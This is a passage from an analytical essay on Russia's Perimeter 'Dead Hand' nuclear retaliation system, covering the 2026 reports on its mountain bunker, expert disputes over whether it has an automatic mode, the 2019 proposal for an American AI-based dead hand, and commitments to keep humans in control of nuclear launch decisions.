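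In a 2011 newspaper interview, the commander of Russia's rocket forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty (Ryabikhin 2019, *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*). Ryabikhin also cites the Russian defence ministry's website, which dates the system's introduction to 1986, a year later than most accounts do.

The Soviet Union had collapsed by the time Washington had good information about Perimeter. The United States had already begun to relax its own precautions, and in 1990 the air force stopped keeping a command aircraft in the air around the clock. These steps were a response to the end of the Cold War and cannot have been a reply to Perimeter, because they came before the first known American interview about it.

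### The 2026 disclosures

In September 2026, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, *The Sunday Times* and the Russian investigative group Dossier Center published new evidence about the mountain bunker, which the Russian military calls Object 1335. Danwatch had collected more than two million procurement documents, which showed that the military's purchases for the site from 2018 to 2024 included more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) adds that the documents mention at least 24 underground chambers.

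The documents show the scale of the building work, but the evidence for an automatic mode comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to work on modernizing it. In 2022 he wrote that specialists were preparing to put its automation on trial duty at Object 1335. Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on full combat duty in 2023. In 2026 Khalin wrote that the site had the technical capability for "an automatic retaliatory strike".

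*Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) reports that Khalin published his claims in a newspaper for rocket forces veterans and said that the leadership could now retaliate in both automated and automatic modes. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of the Russian government, founded the Dossier Center, so his summary is not an independent check on the investigation. Khalin led the project he was describing, so he knows the system well but may not be impartial. He did not claim that anyone had switched on the automatic mode.

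Podvig rejected headlines about a "reactivated" Dead Hand because Russia had never deactivated it. Construction at the mountain began in 1982, after surveys found that radio signals could pass through its rock, and a history of the military unit there shows the site had been operating for some time. He sees the new work as a large upgrade that probably did not change how the command system operates.

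Podvig says that an automatic mode existed as an option in the 1980s, but that no document shows the Soviet system ever running that way. His position was firmer in 2006, when he wrote in reply to a reader that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". The two statements are consistent if in 2006 he meant only the command rockets and later meant the whole command system. The evidence may instead have persuaded him to allow for more automation than he once did.

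Podvig doubts that the last human decision matters much at this stage. An officer deep in a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does what a circuit could do. In the running example, if such an officer would refuse one time in five, q would fall only from 0.5 to 0.4, and the most B would concede would fall from 20 to 16. Podvig worries more about automation at the start, when people or computers judge whether a warning is genuine. The mistaken preliminary command supports his view, since people caught that error at an early stage.

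The Kremlin does not seem to have commented on the reports, but Russian media did. *Russia Has Modernized the "Perimeter" Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System* (Yesina, 2026), published in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, relayed the findings and quoted a Norwegian specialist who linked the work to the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. A state broadcaster's article, *Expert Khodaryonok Explained the Purpose of the Russian "Perimeter" System* (Tyulyubayeva, 2026), quoted the military commentator Mikhail Khodaryonok, who said Perimeter would ensure that an enemy could never escape retaliation by paralysing the leadership. The Russian business news site BFM.ru (2026) reported the more sceptical view of a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, who regarded foreign press accounts of the secret system as mostly assumptions.

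The United States has a general's articles, foreign journalism and television remarks about Perimeter, but no proof it can test. Together they are a very noisy signal of the kind discussed in the previous section. Russia gains some publicity for its backup system without showing that it has given up control.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

The best-known American call to copy the idea is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, which Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin published on the website War on the Rocks in August 2019. They argued that faster and stealthier Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and respond, and that the United States might therefore need an AI-based system with responses chosen in advance.

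Lowther and McGiffin's proposal to automate was only partly a response to Perimeter. The Soviet system served as a precedent, but they mainly wanted to address the speed of the new weapons, which would have been a problem even if Russia had never considered an automatic mode.

The response was mostly hostile. Luke O'Brien answered on the same website that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's centre for AI, said in September 2019 that he strongly favoured military AI except in nuclear command and control.

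The United States also has a weaker case for automating retaliation than the Soviet Union did. American submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack on Washington, so a president who waits does not lose the whole arsenal. A machine would still have to tell a real attack from a false alarm, and there are no records of real nuclear missile attacks for it to learn from. In the running example, the benefit of automating is small and the accident risk, r, is hard to estimate.

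### Commitments to human control

American policy has since moved towards an explicit human role. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In December 2024 Congress included a statement of policy in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision.

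In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding is not a treaty and has no inspections. It also does not rule out AI in warning systems, where Podvig sees the greater danger.

These commitments are the opposite of automating in reply, but they bind the United States only loosely, because a later president can replace a posture review and Congress can amend a law. They also were not mainly a response to Perimeter, since they followed rapid progress in AI.

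### Medvedev, Trump and the submarines

In summer 2025, President Donald Trump shortened a deadline for Russia to end its war in Ukraine. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, called each ultimatum a step towards war. Trump told him to watch his words, and on 31 July Medvedev wrote on Telegram that Trump should remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, while adding that it did not exist in nature.

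The next day, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered, and the public record does not show where they went. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, played down the announcement, saying American submarines were always on duty, and urged caution in nuclear rhetoric.

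Medvedev joked that the machine was imaginary, and he did not threaten that it would respond to any particular act. Trump answered the remark with a visible signal under human control. The episode shows that a reference to automated retaliation can provoke a response, but a blunt nuclear threat that didn't mention a machine might also have provoked one.

### Which reply the record supports

The United States did not attack Perimeter, build a copy or make any known concession because of it. The theory can explain this inaction. Perimeter protected the Soviet Union against nuclear attack and demanded no territory, so D was close to zero and a rival had little reason to respond. But the United States also did not know about the system, which alone would explain why it did nothing. Both explanations predict the same behaviour before 1992, so the record for those years cannot distinguish between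 them.

The period since 1993 is more informative because American specialists have known about Perimeter throughout it. The one prominent proposal to copy the system found little support, which counts against the idea that any step towards automated retaliation will set off a race. This is much weaker evidence about a rule without human control, because the system that Yarynich described, and that Americans had the most reason to believe in, left the decision to officers. A rival that saw proof of a fully automatic system, tied to a demand for territory, would face a choice that the United States never faced with Perimeter.
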